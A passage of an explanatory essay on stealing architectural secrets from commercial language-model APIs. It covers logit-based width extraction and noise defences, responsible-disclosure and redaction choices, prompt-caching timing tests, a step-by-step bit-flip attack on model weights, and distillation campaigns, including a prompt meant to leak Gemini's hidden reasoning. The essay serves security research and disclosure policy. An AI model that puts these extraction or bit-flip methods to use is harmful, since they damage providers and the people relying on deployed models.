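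### Adding noise

Adding noise to the logits can hide the drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues found in preliminary tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage that, as expected, more noise makes extraction less accurate but also makes the outputs less useful.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that the type of noise matters as well as the amount. If the provider adds fresh random noise to every reply, the attacker can repeat the queries and average the results. In their tests, this noise began to fail after about 40 repetitions. Using the same noise for every prompt doesn't help either, because the logits still vary in the same directions. Multiplying each logit by a random factor badly damaged the output and still left the model's width visible.

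Their solution is noise that depends on the prompt and that an outsider can't predict. It works in four steps:

1. The model calculates its final hidden list and its logits as usual.
2. The provider's software puts the hidden list and a secret key through a keyed hash, a function whose results look random to anyone without the key.
3. The software uses the result as the starting point for generating noise, one number per token.
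4. The software adds the noise to the logits, and the model picks its next token from the altered scores.

A repeated prompt gets identical noise, so averaging its replies does not remove the noise. Boyle and colleagues decided against hashing only the last few tokens because an attacker could then end every prompt with the same words and receive the same noise each time.

Noise can push a poor token above a good one. To reduce this damage, they also tried applying the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to the logits before adding noise. Softplus hardly changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones towards zero, so the leading tokens stay well ahead of the rest. Before applying softplus, they multiplied each prompt's logits by a random factor between 1 and 4.

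They tested these defences on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, using 10,000 prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower is better. The probability column shows the average share of probability that moved to different tokens.

| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Width exposed? |
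|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0% | Yes |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28% | 3.58 | 14% | No |
| A constant of 3 added to a tenth of tokens | 44.75% | 6.43 | 47% | No |
| Softplus alone | 57.78% | 3.26 | 48% | Yes, after reversing softplus |
| Softplus with random noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.55% | 3.37 | 50% | No |

The last version resisted every attack the researchers tried and lost only about one point on MMLU, but it moved half of the probability to different tokens. A customer would still get good text, though the logprobs would poorly reflect the original model's confidence.

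Adding noise only to the logprobs a provider returns doesn't close the leak if customers can still use logit bias, because they can recover the clean logits by watching which token the model outputs.

The defence may also work less well on a large commercial service. Copies of a model on different hardware can produce slightly different hidden lists for the same prompt, and a hash turns these differences into completely different noise. An attacker could then average out the noise using replies from different copies. Boyle and colleagues mention an alternative, hashing the full prompt, which would avoid this problem. Their results also don't show how much quality a much larger model would lose. On GPT-2, the random noise in the table's second row raised perplexity from 19.3 to 31.6.

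### Changing the last layer

A provider can make a model look wider than it is by adding columns to its projection matrix. The new columns point in directions that the original ones don't cover, and the software multiplies them by random numbers at every step. This adds a little variation to the logits in each new direction, enough to look real in a graph of singular values but too little to change the predictions much. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

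Customers lose almost nothing, and the provider doesn't have to retrain the model. But fresh random numbers have the same weakness that Boyle and colleagues found in fresh noise. An attacker can repeat each query and average the results, which shrinks the false directions but not the real ones. Deriving the numbers from a keyed hash of the prompt should prevent this, though neither group tested the combination.

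The developer of a new model could avoid the leak altogether by splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear function in between, and making the intermediate dimension at least as large as the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have at least 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest architectures without this bottleneck, such as models that read and write bytes instead of tokens. Because there are only 256 possible bytes, a model with thousands of hidden numbers can produce any list of 256 logits, so the lists don't reveal its width. Such a model must write several bytes in place of each token, and a provider would have to train it from scratch.

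### What providers offer now

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, still listed both settings. Customers could request up to 20 logprobs per token, although support varied by model. The limit on combining the settings matters more than it did in 2024, because the original attack would reveal 19 logits per query with 20 logprobs, instead of four.

OpenAI's newest models mostly don't return logprobs. As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request that makes the model reason before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they don't support logprobs at all. The restriction doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when a developer turns reasoning off.

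The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove. Even if Astra accepts a logit bias, the search without logprobs would be much harder, because developers can't set the temperature to zero on a model that is reasoning.

Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. This was more than a year after the extraction paper, so Google presumably didn't consider logprobs alone a serious risk. Developers report that it has since withdrawn them from newer models. One wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail with a message that the models didn't support logprobs. Around August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that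 neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned logprobs, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Other developers had lost them on Gemini 2.5 as well.

Weights & Biases, a company that provides tools and hosting for AI developers, still listed both settings in its API specification in May 2026. A company that hosts only open models can offer them without risk because the widths of those models are public.

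### What customers have lost

Developers now have good substitutes for some uses of logit bias. OpenAI's API can force a reply to follow a fixed data format, and a developer can write a grammar that restricts what the model sends to an outside tool. These features constrain output better than adjusting tokens one at a time, but they can't make a word slightly more or less likely.

Logprobs are harder to replace. In the OpenAI forum thread about GPT-5, a developer described using them to score how confident a model was in its answers. The developer had to drop them after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini, and asked what else would work. Researchers who study calibration have the same problem. They check, for example, whether a model is right 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. Without logprobs, they can ask the same question many times and count the answers, which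 costs more and is less precise. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, but that measures something different.

Customers also lose a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues showed how to use full lists of logits to detect an unannounced change to a model. If the logits change but the directions in which they vary stay the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the directions change too, it has probably retrained the whole model.

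These losses can't all be attributed to the extraction attack. Commenters on OpenAI's forum say that its reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview. Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly linked the recent removals to extraction. Logprobs also help competitors with distillation, which gives providers another reason to withhold them.

### Judging a fix before publication

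Researchers should first repeat the original measurement on the live service, with the same model, prompts and settings. They also need the provider's permission for this, which the disclosure agreement can include. They should run the final test shortly before publication, because an API can change without notice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers comparing OpenAI models found that GPT-5.4 returned an error when they asked for two or more logprobs. A later post reported that the model would return 20.

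If the original attack fails after a fix, that shows only that this particular method no longer works. Boyle and colleagues found that softplus alone hid the width from the standard count of singular values, but an attacker who reversed the function could recover it. When they also added a constant to some of the tokens after applying softplus, an attack designed for that defence still estimated the width at about 3,600, compared with the true value of 4,096. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as attacks, so a provider may have little outside evidence that its fix works in practice.

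The researchers should therefore try the cheapest attack that the fix leaves open. After the 2024 changes, that was the search that used logit bias without logprobs. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits. The researchers should also test grammars, because a grammar that permits only two tokens could show which has the higher logit. They don't need to extract the width again, since recovering a few hundred logits on one prompt is enough to estimate the number of queries per logit.

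The researchers can use this number to calculate what the attack would still cost and tell the provider. For a width of 4,096, they might report that an attacker now needs at least 62 million queries (about $310 at 2024 prices) instead of 4.2 million. The published paper should use a round example like this one, because readers could work out the real model's width from an exact query count.

There is no general rule for how high the cost has to be. A leaked width harms the provider, not its customers, so the researchers can reasonably let the provider decide whether a 15-fold increase is enough, as long as it has seen the figure before they publish.

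## Deciding what to leave out of the paper

After a provider closes or narrows a leak, the researchers still have to decide how much of their finding to publish. A paper on an extraction attack could contain anything from a bare statement that a flaw exists to the recovered weights. Carlini and colleagues published almost everything except the weights and the widths of two models.

### What the 2024 paper contains

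| Part of the finding | What Carlini and colleagues published |
|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Yes, naming GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 among the affected models |
| Method | Yes, with proofs |
| Code | Pseudocode for the main algorithms |
| Costs | Yes, in dollars and as rounded upper limits on queries |
| Widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 | Yes |
| Widths of two GPT-3.5 models | No |
| Recovered weights of ada and babbage | No, only the size of the remaining error |

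Someone who knows linear algebra could implement the attack from the pseudocode, so withholding the finished code would have protected very little. Publishing the recovered matrices would have made public about 51 million of ada's weights and 103 million of babbage's, and it would have proved little because only OpenAI had the original weights to compare them with.

Leaving out the widths did little to weaken the paper's evidence, because OpenAI had confirmed that they were correct. Readers learn that the attack finds the exact width of a current commercial model, but they don't learn the width itself. A team whose provider won't confirm a result could publish a cryptographic commitment instead. The researchers combine the width with a long random string, put both through a hash function and publish the hash. When they later reveal the string and the width, anyone can check that they had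 the width when they published the hash. Without the random string, a reader could hash every plausible width and look for a match.

Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons for printing the other three widths. Nobody had confirmed them before, and the models were deprecated, so publication would do no harm. The second reason fits ada and babbage, which OpenAI had retired in January 2024, better than it fits babbage-002. OpenAI still listed a price for babbage-002 in September 2025, and the researchers had declined to extract its matrix to protect its weights. They may have used "deprecated" to mean that the model was still on sale but that OpenAI advised against using it. Either way, they published the width of a model that customers could still use, presumably with OpenAI's agreement.

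### What is known of OpenAI's reasons

Carlini and colleagues described their decision to withhold the widths in three slightly different ways. In the note to their table, they write that OpenAI asked them to do it. In the main text, they write that they decided on it "in discussions with OpenAI", and in their blog post they call it part of their disclosure agreement. These accounts are compatible, since a request can become a term of an agreement. One of the researchers also worked at OpenAI, which makes it harder to separate the company's wishes from the team's own judgement.

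None of the three accounts gives OpenAI's reason, so any specific explanation is inference. The closest they come is the researchers' remark that disclosure was harmless for deprecated models, which implies that they thought it might be harmful for current ones. OpenAI cited competition and safety as general grounds for secrecy in its GPT-4 report a year earlier, but that report concerned a different model.

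The lecture slides *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) list four reasons why companies keep models closed: money, liability, security and safety. Liability hardly applies to a model's width. The slides' example is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, and knowing the width doesn't help show what text a company trained a model on. Safety is also a weak reason to withhold the width, because it is a tiny part of what someone needs to know to build a model, and gpt-3.5-turbo was no longer OpenAI's most capable model.

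Security is a little more plausible as a reason to withhold the width. Carlini and colleagues suggest that knowing the last layer makes a model slightly less of a black box and might help with future attacks. But knowing only the width saves an attacker almost nothing in the attack they describe, because anyone who recovers the layer's whole matrix learns the width along the way. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200, while recovering the whole matrix would cost an estimated $2,000.

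The most likely reason is therefore money. A competitor who knew the width could guess the number of parameters, then the computing cost of each token, and then how far OpenAI could cut its prices. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent, since letting researchers publish one extracted secret would make it harder to refuse the next request.

### Methods and facts

A provider can block a method by changing its API, but a fact such as a model's width stays true until the provider replaces the model.

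Methods and facts also differ in who benefits from publication. Other providers need the method to check their own APIs, and researchers who design defences need it to test their designs. The width of gpt-3.5-turbo wouldn't help anyone else secure a model. This is a good argument for the 2024 decision to publish the method after the fix and withhold the width. Panfilov and colleagues did much the same with hidden reasoning in 2026, publishing the method after the fix and deleting the passwords and keys they had recovered.

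The distinction is imperfect. OpenAI's change made the last-layer attack about 15 times as expensive but didn't stop it, so publishing the method still helped anyone willing to pay. Some methods don't rely on a setting that a provider can switch off. For example, a provider could defeat Li's test of obscure facts only by making the model refuse questions that customers want answered. Telling the provider about such a method in advance achieves little, because the provider has nothing to fix before publication.

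A model's width has little commercial value once the model is retired, which was the researchers' argument for publishing ada's. But providers often build a new version by training the previous one further, as Google describes in the model cards for its Flash models, and further training doesn't normally change the width. A researcher who publishes a retired version's width may therefore also be revealing its successor's.

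An agreement to withhold a fact should name the event that ends the agreement, such as the retirement of the last model with the same width. Otherwise the width may stay secret because nobody thinks to ask again. The July 2024 version of the paper still has asterisks for both GPT-3.5 models.

### Whether the asterisks hide the number

A redaction can fail if other numbers in the paper depend on the missing one. Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models but used them to calculate the published estimated cost of recovering each matrix. They don't discuss whether a reader could work out the widths from these costs, but their formula makes this easy to check.

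Recovering a matrix takes about l × h/4 queries, where l is the size of the vocabulary and h is the width. The paper gives an upper limit of 400 million queries, and the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. So:

h < 4 × 400,000,000 / 100,000 = 16,000

The limit of 40 million queries for finding the width, h, reveals slightly more. That step takes about h²/4 queries, so h is below about 12,650. Both results assume four logits per query. If the researchers read more than four by making the model repeat a token, the true limits are higher.

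These limits exclude almost nothing, since even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, has a width of 12,288, which is below both. The dollar figures add no information either. Other estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo imply a price of roughly $5 per million queries, so 400 million queries would cost $2,000. That is the figure printed for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it may be the same rounded limit converted to dollars.

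A more determined reader might try to infer the GPT-3.5 widths from how the researchers rounded the numbers for the three models whose widths they published. The printed limits on matrix queries for those three are between 1.03 and 1.55 times what the formula gives, after correcting the apparent misprint for babbage-002. If the same were true of the GPT-3.5 models, their widths would be between about 10,300 and 15,600. The printed limits on the queries needed to find the width are 3.8 to 7.6 times the formula's result, which would imply a width between about 4,600 and 6,500. The two ranges don't overlap, so the rounding isn't consistent enough to reveal the widths.

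The redacted width therefore stays hidden, but only because the researchers rounded their query estimate so heavily. If they had given an exact estimate of 102.4 million queries for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, a reader could have multiplied by four, divided by the vocabulary size and found a width of 4,096. Before publishing a redacted paper, researchers could ask a colleague who doesn't know the number to try to work it out from the draft, including its graphs. A plot of singular values with a numbered axis, for example, would reveal the width.

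### An outside estimate within days

Within days of the paper's release, Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width. As an independent team, they had no agreement with OpenAI to withhold anything.

They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of logprobs from version 0125 of the model between 1 and 19 February 2024. The sharp drop in the sorted singular values came between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took this as an upper limit because errors in the data can add false directions but can't remove real ones.

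To get from there to 4,096, they relied on the habits of model developers. Widths are usually powers of two or sums of powers of two, which left two likely candidates:

- 4,096, or 2¹²
- 4,608, or 2¹² + 2⁹

Finlayson and colleagues thought a width of 4,096 was more likely. Each corrupted list can add one false direction, so 504 bad lists would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to be 4,600 wide. The errors could have come from the researchers' code or from OpenAI's servers.

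This is possible, but only if about one list in twelve was bad. The researchers had to sort the API's inconsistent answers by the copy of the model that produced them, and occasional sorting failures would produce this kind of error. Their tests on open models, where the drop came at precisely the right place, don't help settle this because those models weren't behind an unreliable API.

The other candidate, 4,608, needs no such explanation because it already lies within the measured range. OpenAI has also used a width of this type before. Carlini and colleagues found that babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is 2¹⁰ + 2⁹. On the published evidence, the width was probably either 4,096 or 4,608, and the case for preferring 4,096 is weak.

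For most purposes, the difference between a width of 4,096 and one of 4,608 is minor. In a standard design with 32 layers, the first gives about 6.4 billion parameters and the second about 8.2 billion, excluding embeddings. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion parameters, fewer than most earlier estimates, which they attributed to hearsay. They allowed for an exception if it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which case their estimate could be wrong by a much larger factor than the choice of width would introduce.

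The paper's summary leaves out much of this uncertainty. The abstract gives the width as "about 4,096", and the introduction gives it simply as 4,096. Someone who reads only those sections wouldn't know that the measurement was 4,600 to 4,650.

The estimate is also for a different version of the model, 0125. The other paper uses asterisks in place of the widths of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Versions 0125 and 1106 may have had the same width, but Finlayson and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might have changed the model's size over time. So strictly speaking, they didn't reveal either of the withheld numbers.

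Finlayson and his coauthors don't report notifying OpenAI before publication or receiving confirmation from the company afterwards. They argued that the leak's benefits to customers outweighed any known harm to providers. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed their figure for the model's width since. Finlayson's slides from April 2026 mention the 2024 work but give no confirmed width.

The team that published an estimated width couldn't check it, and Carlini and colleagues, who knew the exact width, had agreed not to publish it. The July version of their paper cites the other paper but doesn't give the widths. They could hardly comment on the estimate without breaking their agreement, because even calling it wrong would have ruled out a candidate. Researchers who agree to withhold a number should therefore settle in advance what they may say if someone else publishes an estimate.

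### Why two teams found the same leak

The coincidence is less surprising because the attack mainly combines two ideas that were already public. Researchers had known since at least 2018 that a narrow last layer limits the outputs a language model can produce. In November 2023 John Morris and others published a way to recover a model's full output by adjusting the logit bias, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge.

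OpenAI had known about the flaw since December but left the API open while the Southern California team collected its data. The team finished on 19 February, 13 days before OpenAI restricted the API. If OpenAI had acted in January, the team would have needed the slower search without logprobs, which would have cost thousands of dollars more, and they might well have decided against it.

An earlier fix would therefore have done more than the asterisks to keep outsiders from estimating the width. The request to withhold the width bound only the people who had reported the flaw. A provider that wants to keep such a number secret should restrict the API early, even with a temporary measure that inconveniences customers, and use the rest of the disclosure window to design a better one.

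### A published fact about a model on sale

A year later, another team told OpenAI about a leak and then published an architectural detail of a model that customers could still buy. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, studied prompt caching, which providers use to save computation. When a new prompt begins with the same words as a recent one, the provider can reuse the stored calculations for the shared part and reply faster.

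This shortcut works in a decoder-only Transformer because each token draws only on the tokens before it. The calculations for "The ship sailed into the" are therefore the same whether the next word is "harbour" or "bay". In an encoder, every token also draws on later ones, so changing the last word changes the calculations for all the others and the provider can't reuse them. If prompts with the same beginning and different endings get faster replies, the model isn't an encoder.

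Gu and colleagues tested for this in September and October 2024 as follows:

1. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, so that the provider's servers would store the calculations.
2. They sent another prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the reply.
3. They repeated this with fresh prompts until they had 250 timings, and collected another 250 for prompts the servers had never seen.
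4. They used a statistical test to compare the two sets of times, counting a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

Almost all chat models are decoder-only, so the test reveals nothing new about their architecture. Embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, may or may not be decoder-only. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture of its embedding models, and the test detected the shortcut in one of them, text-embedding-3-small. The researchers also checked that changing the end of the text changed the embedding, which ruled out that OpenAI was just returning a stored answer. They concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a Transformer.

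Gu and colleagues were mainly concerned about privacy. Seven of the 17 providers they tested, including OpenAI, shared stored calculations among all their customers. One customer could send a guess at someone else's prompt and learn from a fast reply that the guess was probably right. Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, gave them 60 days and then waited longer. At least five made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's calculations between customers. The researchers published the paper in February 2025 with the architectural finding, the code and the data.

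The researchers acknowledge that a provider might lose some of its intellectual property through this kind of leak. They don't mention OpenAI asking them to leave the finding out, and it may not have asked. The finding is also much less revealing than a model's width, because it shows only which broad type of network the model uses and gives no indication of its size.

Leaving out text-embedding-3-small's architecture would have been difficult in any case. The paper's results list each product in which the researchers found shared calculations, with a column for prompts that have the same beginning and different endings. Any specialist who saw text-embedding-3-small marked in that column could deduce that it was decoder-only. Hiding this would have meant hiding which OpenAI product had exposed its customers, who had good reason to know. GPT-3.5's width was easier to remove because only a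 few rounded costs in the paper depended on it.

OpenAI's fix may not have stopped the architectural leak either. It prevents customers from detecting each other's prompts, but the test for architecture works within a single account. Gu and colleagues point out that a provider can block this test by switching the shortcut off, or possibly by delaying fast replies to match slow ones. They leave that decision to the provider, since only its own secrets are at stake.

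### Sizes of closed models in later papers

More recent papers have freely published size estimates for closed models, but none as precise as those from the 2024 attack. Li gives estimates for 97 proprietary models, each with a range that extends about threefold in either direction. For example, an estimate of 300 billion parameters has a range of 100 to 900 billion. The questions and software are public, so anyone with ordinary API access can use them to estimate the size of a new model when it comes out.

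*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gives only lower limits on model size. The method uses famous texts, such as classic novels and religious works, that almost every developer includes in its training data. It measures how accurately a model predicts the next word in fragments of various lengths. A model can memorise only as much as its parameters can hold, so very accurate predictions imply a certain minimum size. The limits were good enough to rank a company's models by size. They also suggested that some developers had greatly enlarged their models between generations while others had kept theirs below a ceiling.

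A provider and a researcher could also agree to publish ranges like these as a compromise. For example, Carlini's team could have offered to print that the GPT-3.5 widths were between 2,000 and 10,000, which would have told a competitor very little. They didn't need to because they had OpenAI's confirmation, but a team without a provider's confirmation could use a range to show that it had measured something.

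Ellis and colleagues avoided having to decide what to leave out by reporting results for 32 open models, whose widths are already public. Their attack recovered the exact width of four models and came within 10% for 12, including those four. With their average error of 23%, the estimate for a true width of 4,096 could fall between about 3,150 and 5,040, a range that includes both candidate widths for gpt-3.5-turbo.

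They also found that the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, that is over $200,000 to find an approximate width. Their paper gives the full method but no provider's secrets. A company with that much to spend could use the method on a competitor's model and keep the result private.

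## Whether withholding architectural details reduces risk

Leaving a model's width out of a paper is worthwhile only if the number would otherwise stay unknown, an attacker or competitor could use it, and publishing it would do more harm than good. The outside estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width has already cast doubt on the first condition. The other two depend on what attackers, competitors and customers can do with architectural details.

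### What an attacker could do

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. They didn't know how dangerous attacks like theirs are, or whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation already does. One use they suggested for the recovered layer was to watch whether it changes, which might show how a provider's fine-tuning service works. That requires the layer's weights, not just its width.

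The width is also easy to guess. If developers choose multiples of 128 between 1,024 and 16,384, there are only 121 possible widths, and an attacker whose method needed the right one could try them all. A complete architecture is much harder to guess, because it also includes the number of layers, the number of attention heads and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts.

Some attacks do start from a known architecture. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, describe how an attacker could ruin a language model by changing a few bits in the memory that holds its weights. The attacker uses a technique such as Rowhammer, which accesses one row of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row. Earlier attacks of this type on language models needed the victim's exact weights and some of its data. This one needs only the victim's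 architecture and a public model that shares it:

1. The attacker runs the public model on public text and measures how much each layer changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. The layer that changes it most becomes the target.
2. Within that layer, the attacker scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the input it acts on, or |W_ij| · ‖A_j‖.
3. On the public copy, the attacker flips the most significant bit of each high-scoring weight in turn and records the positions that do the most damage.
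4. The attacker flips the bits at the same positions in the victim's memory.

Almalky and colleagues tested bit-flip attacks on six open models. With the weights compressed to 4 bits, flipping a single bit cut Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 39.5% to 23.5%. Random guessing gives 25%. Mistral 7B took 24 flips to fall from 56.9% to 22.9%. When the attacker also had the test questions, two flips made an 8-bit version of Llama 2 7B choose answer C every time.

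These effects are severe, but the attack is difficult because the attacker has to share hardware with the victim and find out where the weights are in memory. An attacker who shares a server with the victim may not need a paper to learn the architecture, since that access can already reveal the sizes of the model's hidden layers.

The attack also seems to need the weights of a similar model, not just the architecture, because the score in step 2 includes the size of each weight. In Almalky and colleagues' example, the victim is a hospital that runs its own fine-tuned version of a public model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so the vulnerable positions stay the same. Two models trained separately, even with the same architecture, will normally have their important weights in different places, because a network works equally well with its neurons in any order. None of the experiments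 uses the weights of one model to attack a separately trained model with the same architecture.

The hospital's sensitive fact is therefore which public model it started from. Nobody outside OpenAI has a model closely related to gpt-3.5-turbo to practise on, and publishing gpt-3.5-turbo's width wouldn't give them one. Almalky and colleagues also say that organisations commonly describe their models' designs in public documents, which is true of open models but much less true of OpenAI's and Google's best ones.

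### Copying a model without knowing its architecture

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described large campaigns to copy their models' behaviour by distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. In one instruction, the attackers told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, hoping it would reveal the full reasoning that Google normally summarises. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

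Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, OpenAI described the July campaign against its hidden reasoning.

| Model targeted | Alleged operator | Scale | What the operator sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
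| Claude | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Claude | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision, and later reasoning traces |
| Claude | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
| OpenAI's models | Partly people linked to Moonshot AI | 16,000 suspicious requests in two days | Hidden reasoning |

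The companies published little evidence for these attributions, and Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. But the descriptions of what the operators asked for don't depend on who they were, and none of the operators in the table sought a model's width or number of layers.

MiniMax's campaign is the clearest sign that someone can copy a model without knowing its architectural details. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model, the campaign's operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. They couldn't have known how the new model's architecture differed from the old one's, and apparently didn't need to.

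The campaigns don't prove that copiers wouldn't be interested in a model's width, because the last-layer attack didn't work on Claude's API and the operators couldn't have used it.

Copiers may not need an account with the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some developers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning and were now combining model outputs with synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferences.

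OpenAI has also measured how much hidden information helps someone copy a model, though it tested only hidden reasoning. In a study described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, OpenAI trained student models from the same starting model on a stronger model's work. It trained some on what a customer sees, which is the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, and others on the exact reasoning traces. The tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

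After the first stage of training, the students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, they did better only with the most computation OpenAI tested. With less, the students trained on summaries did better. These results only partly support OpenAI's conclusion that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills, because someone copying from the visible output alone already gets much of the benefit.

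OpenAI reports no similar test for architecture, and it's hard to see how knowing the teacher model's width would help train a student model, which can have a different width.

Recent defences from Anthropic and OpenAI protect outputs. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that these methods control how reasoning moves between accounts, use a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and ban or limit repeat offenders. OpenAI says the success rate of attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

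Defences against copying may move the problem elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports anonymous claims that Anthropic's defences pushed copiers towards OpenAI. If that is right, copiers choose their target by how easily they can collect its outputs, and keeping an architecture secret does little to deter them.

### What a competitor learns from a model's size

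A developer who wants to know which widths work well can look at open models. Meta and Google publish the full architecture of LLaMA and Gemma, and many leading Chinese models also have public weights. Anyone can read off their widths and their numbers of layers and experts, then test how well each combination performs. The width of one closed model adds one data point to the many already available, and it comes without the weights needed to learn why the model works.

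Finlayson and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that discovering the width doesn't let a competitor fully recover the last layer or improve its own model.

A competitor can learn more about a model's cost than about its design from its size. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 billion operations per token. An ordinary model with a width of 4,096 and about 6.4 billion parameters needs about 13 billion. In 2024, a rival that had assumed gpt-3.5-turbo was as large as GPT-3 would have had to divide its estimate of OpenAI's computing costs by 27.

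The rival would have learned that OpenAI had room to lower its prices, and also that a model of about 7 billion parameters could be good enough to sell to millions of people. A company that knows a small model can do a job will try harder to build one. This is probably the best commercial argument for withholding the GPT-3.5 widths.

The argument is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, because width is a poor guide to their size. Competitors can also make rougher estimates with methods such as those of Li and of Ellis and colleagues. An exact width would improve these estimates, but mainly when combined with other leaked facts. A provider can reasonably worry about the combination even if each fact is harmless by itself.

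The harm in all these cases falls on the provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly doesn't consider distillation a typical risk for average users, because it doesn't affect the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service. The provider's commercial loss still matters, and a researcher may agree to prevent it in return for permission to test. But calling that loss a safety risk would overstate the harm that the asterisks prevent.

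### Checking which model a provider serves

Customers have their own reason to look inside a model. They pay for a named model and usually can't tell whether the provider is running it. Zhou and colleagues call this the problem of "service integrity", which requires that the answers a customer receives stay close to those of the model in the contract, and that the bill match the published price for the tokens actually used. The risk is greater when customers buy through a reseller, which could substitute a cheaper model.

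Researchers have neglected the subject. Of the 120 studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 13.3% were about service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side.

The last-layer leak offers a way to check. A customer can compare a model's logits, and the directions in which they vary, before and after a suspected update. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows:

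| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same directions | No update |
| Different logits, same directions | A new hidden prompt, or further training of only part of the model |
| Different logits, a few directions changed | A LoRA update |
| Different logits, different directions | Further training of the whole model |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources and makes only a limited change to each matrix. If a developer applies a LoRA update of rank 16 to the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096, at least 4,080 of the original directions remain. Finlayson and colleagues proposed looking for this pattern but left an efficient way to find it to future work.

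A tester can also use the directions to identify the model. In the four-token toy model, harbour's logit always equals twice bay's plus fog's, and sunset's equals bay's plus fog's. The toy model could have produced the list (4, 3, 1, 2), which satisfies both rules, but not (4, 2, 1, 2), which breaks the second. With a real model, the tester finds the combination of known outputs that comes closest to the new one and measures the difference between them.

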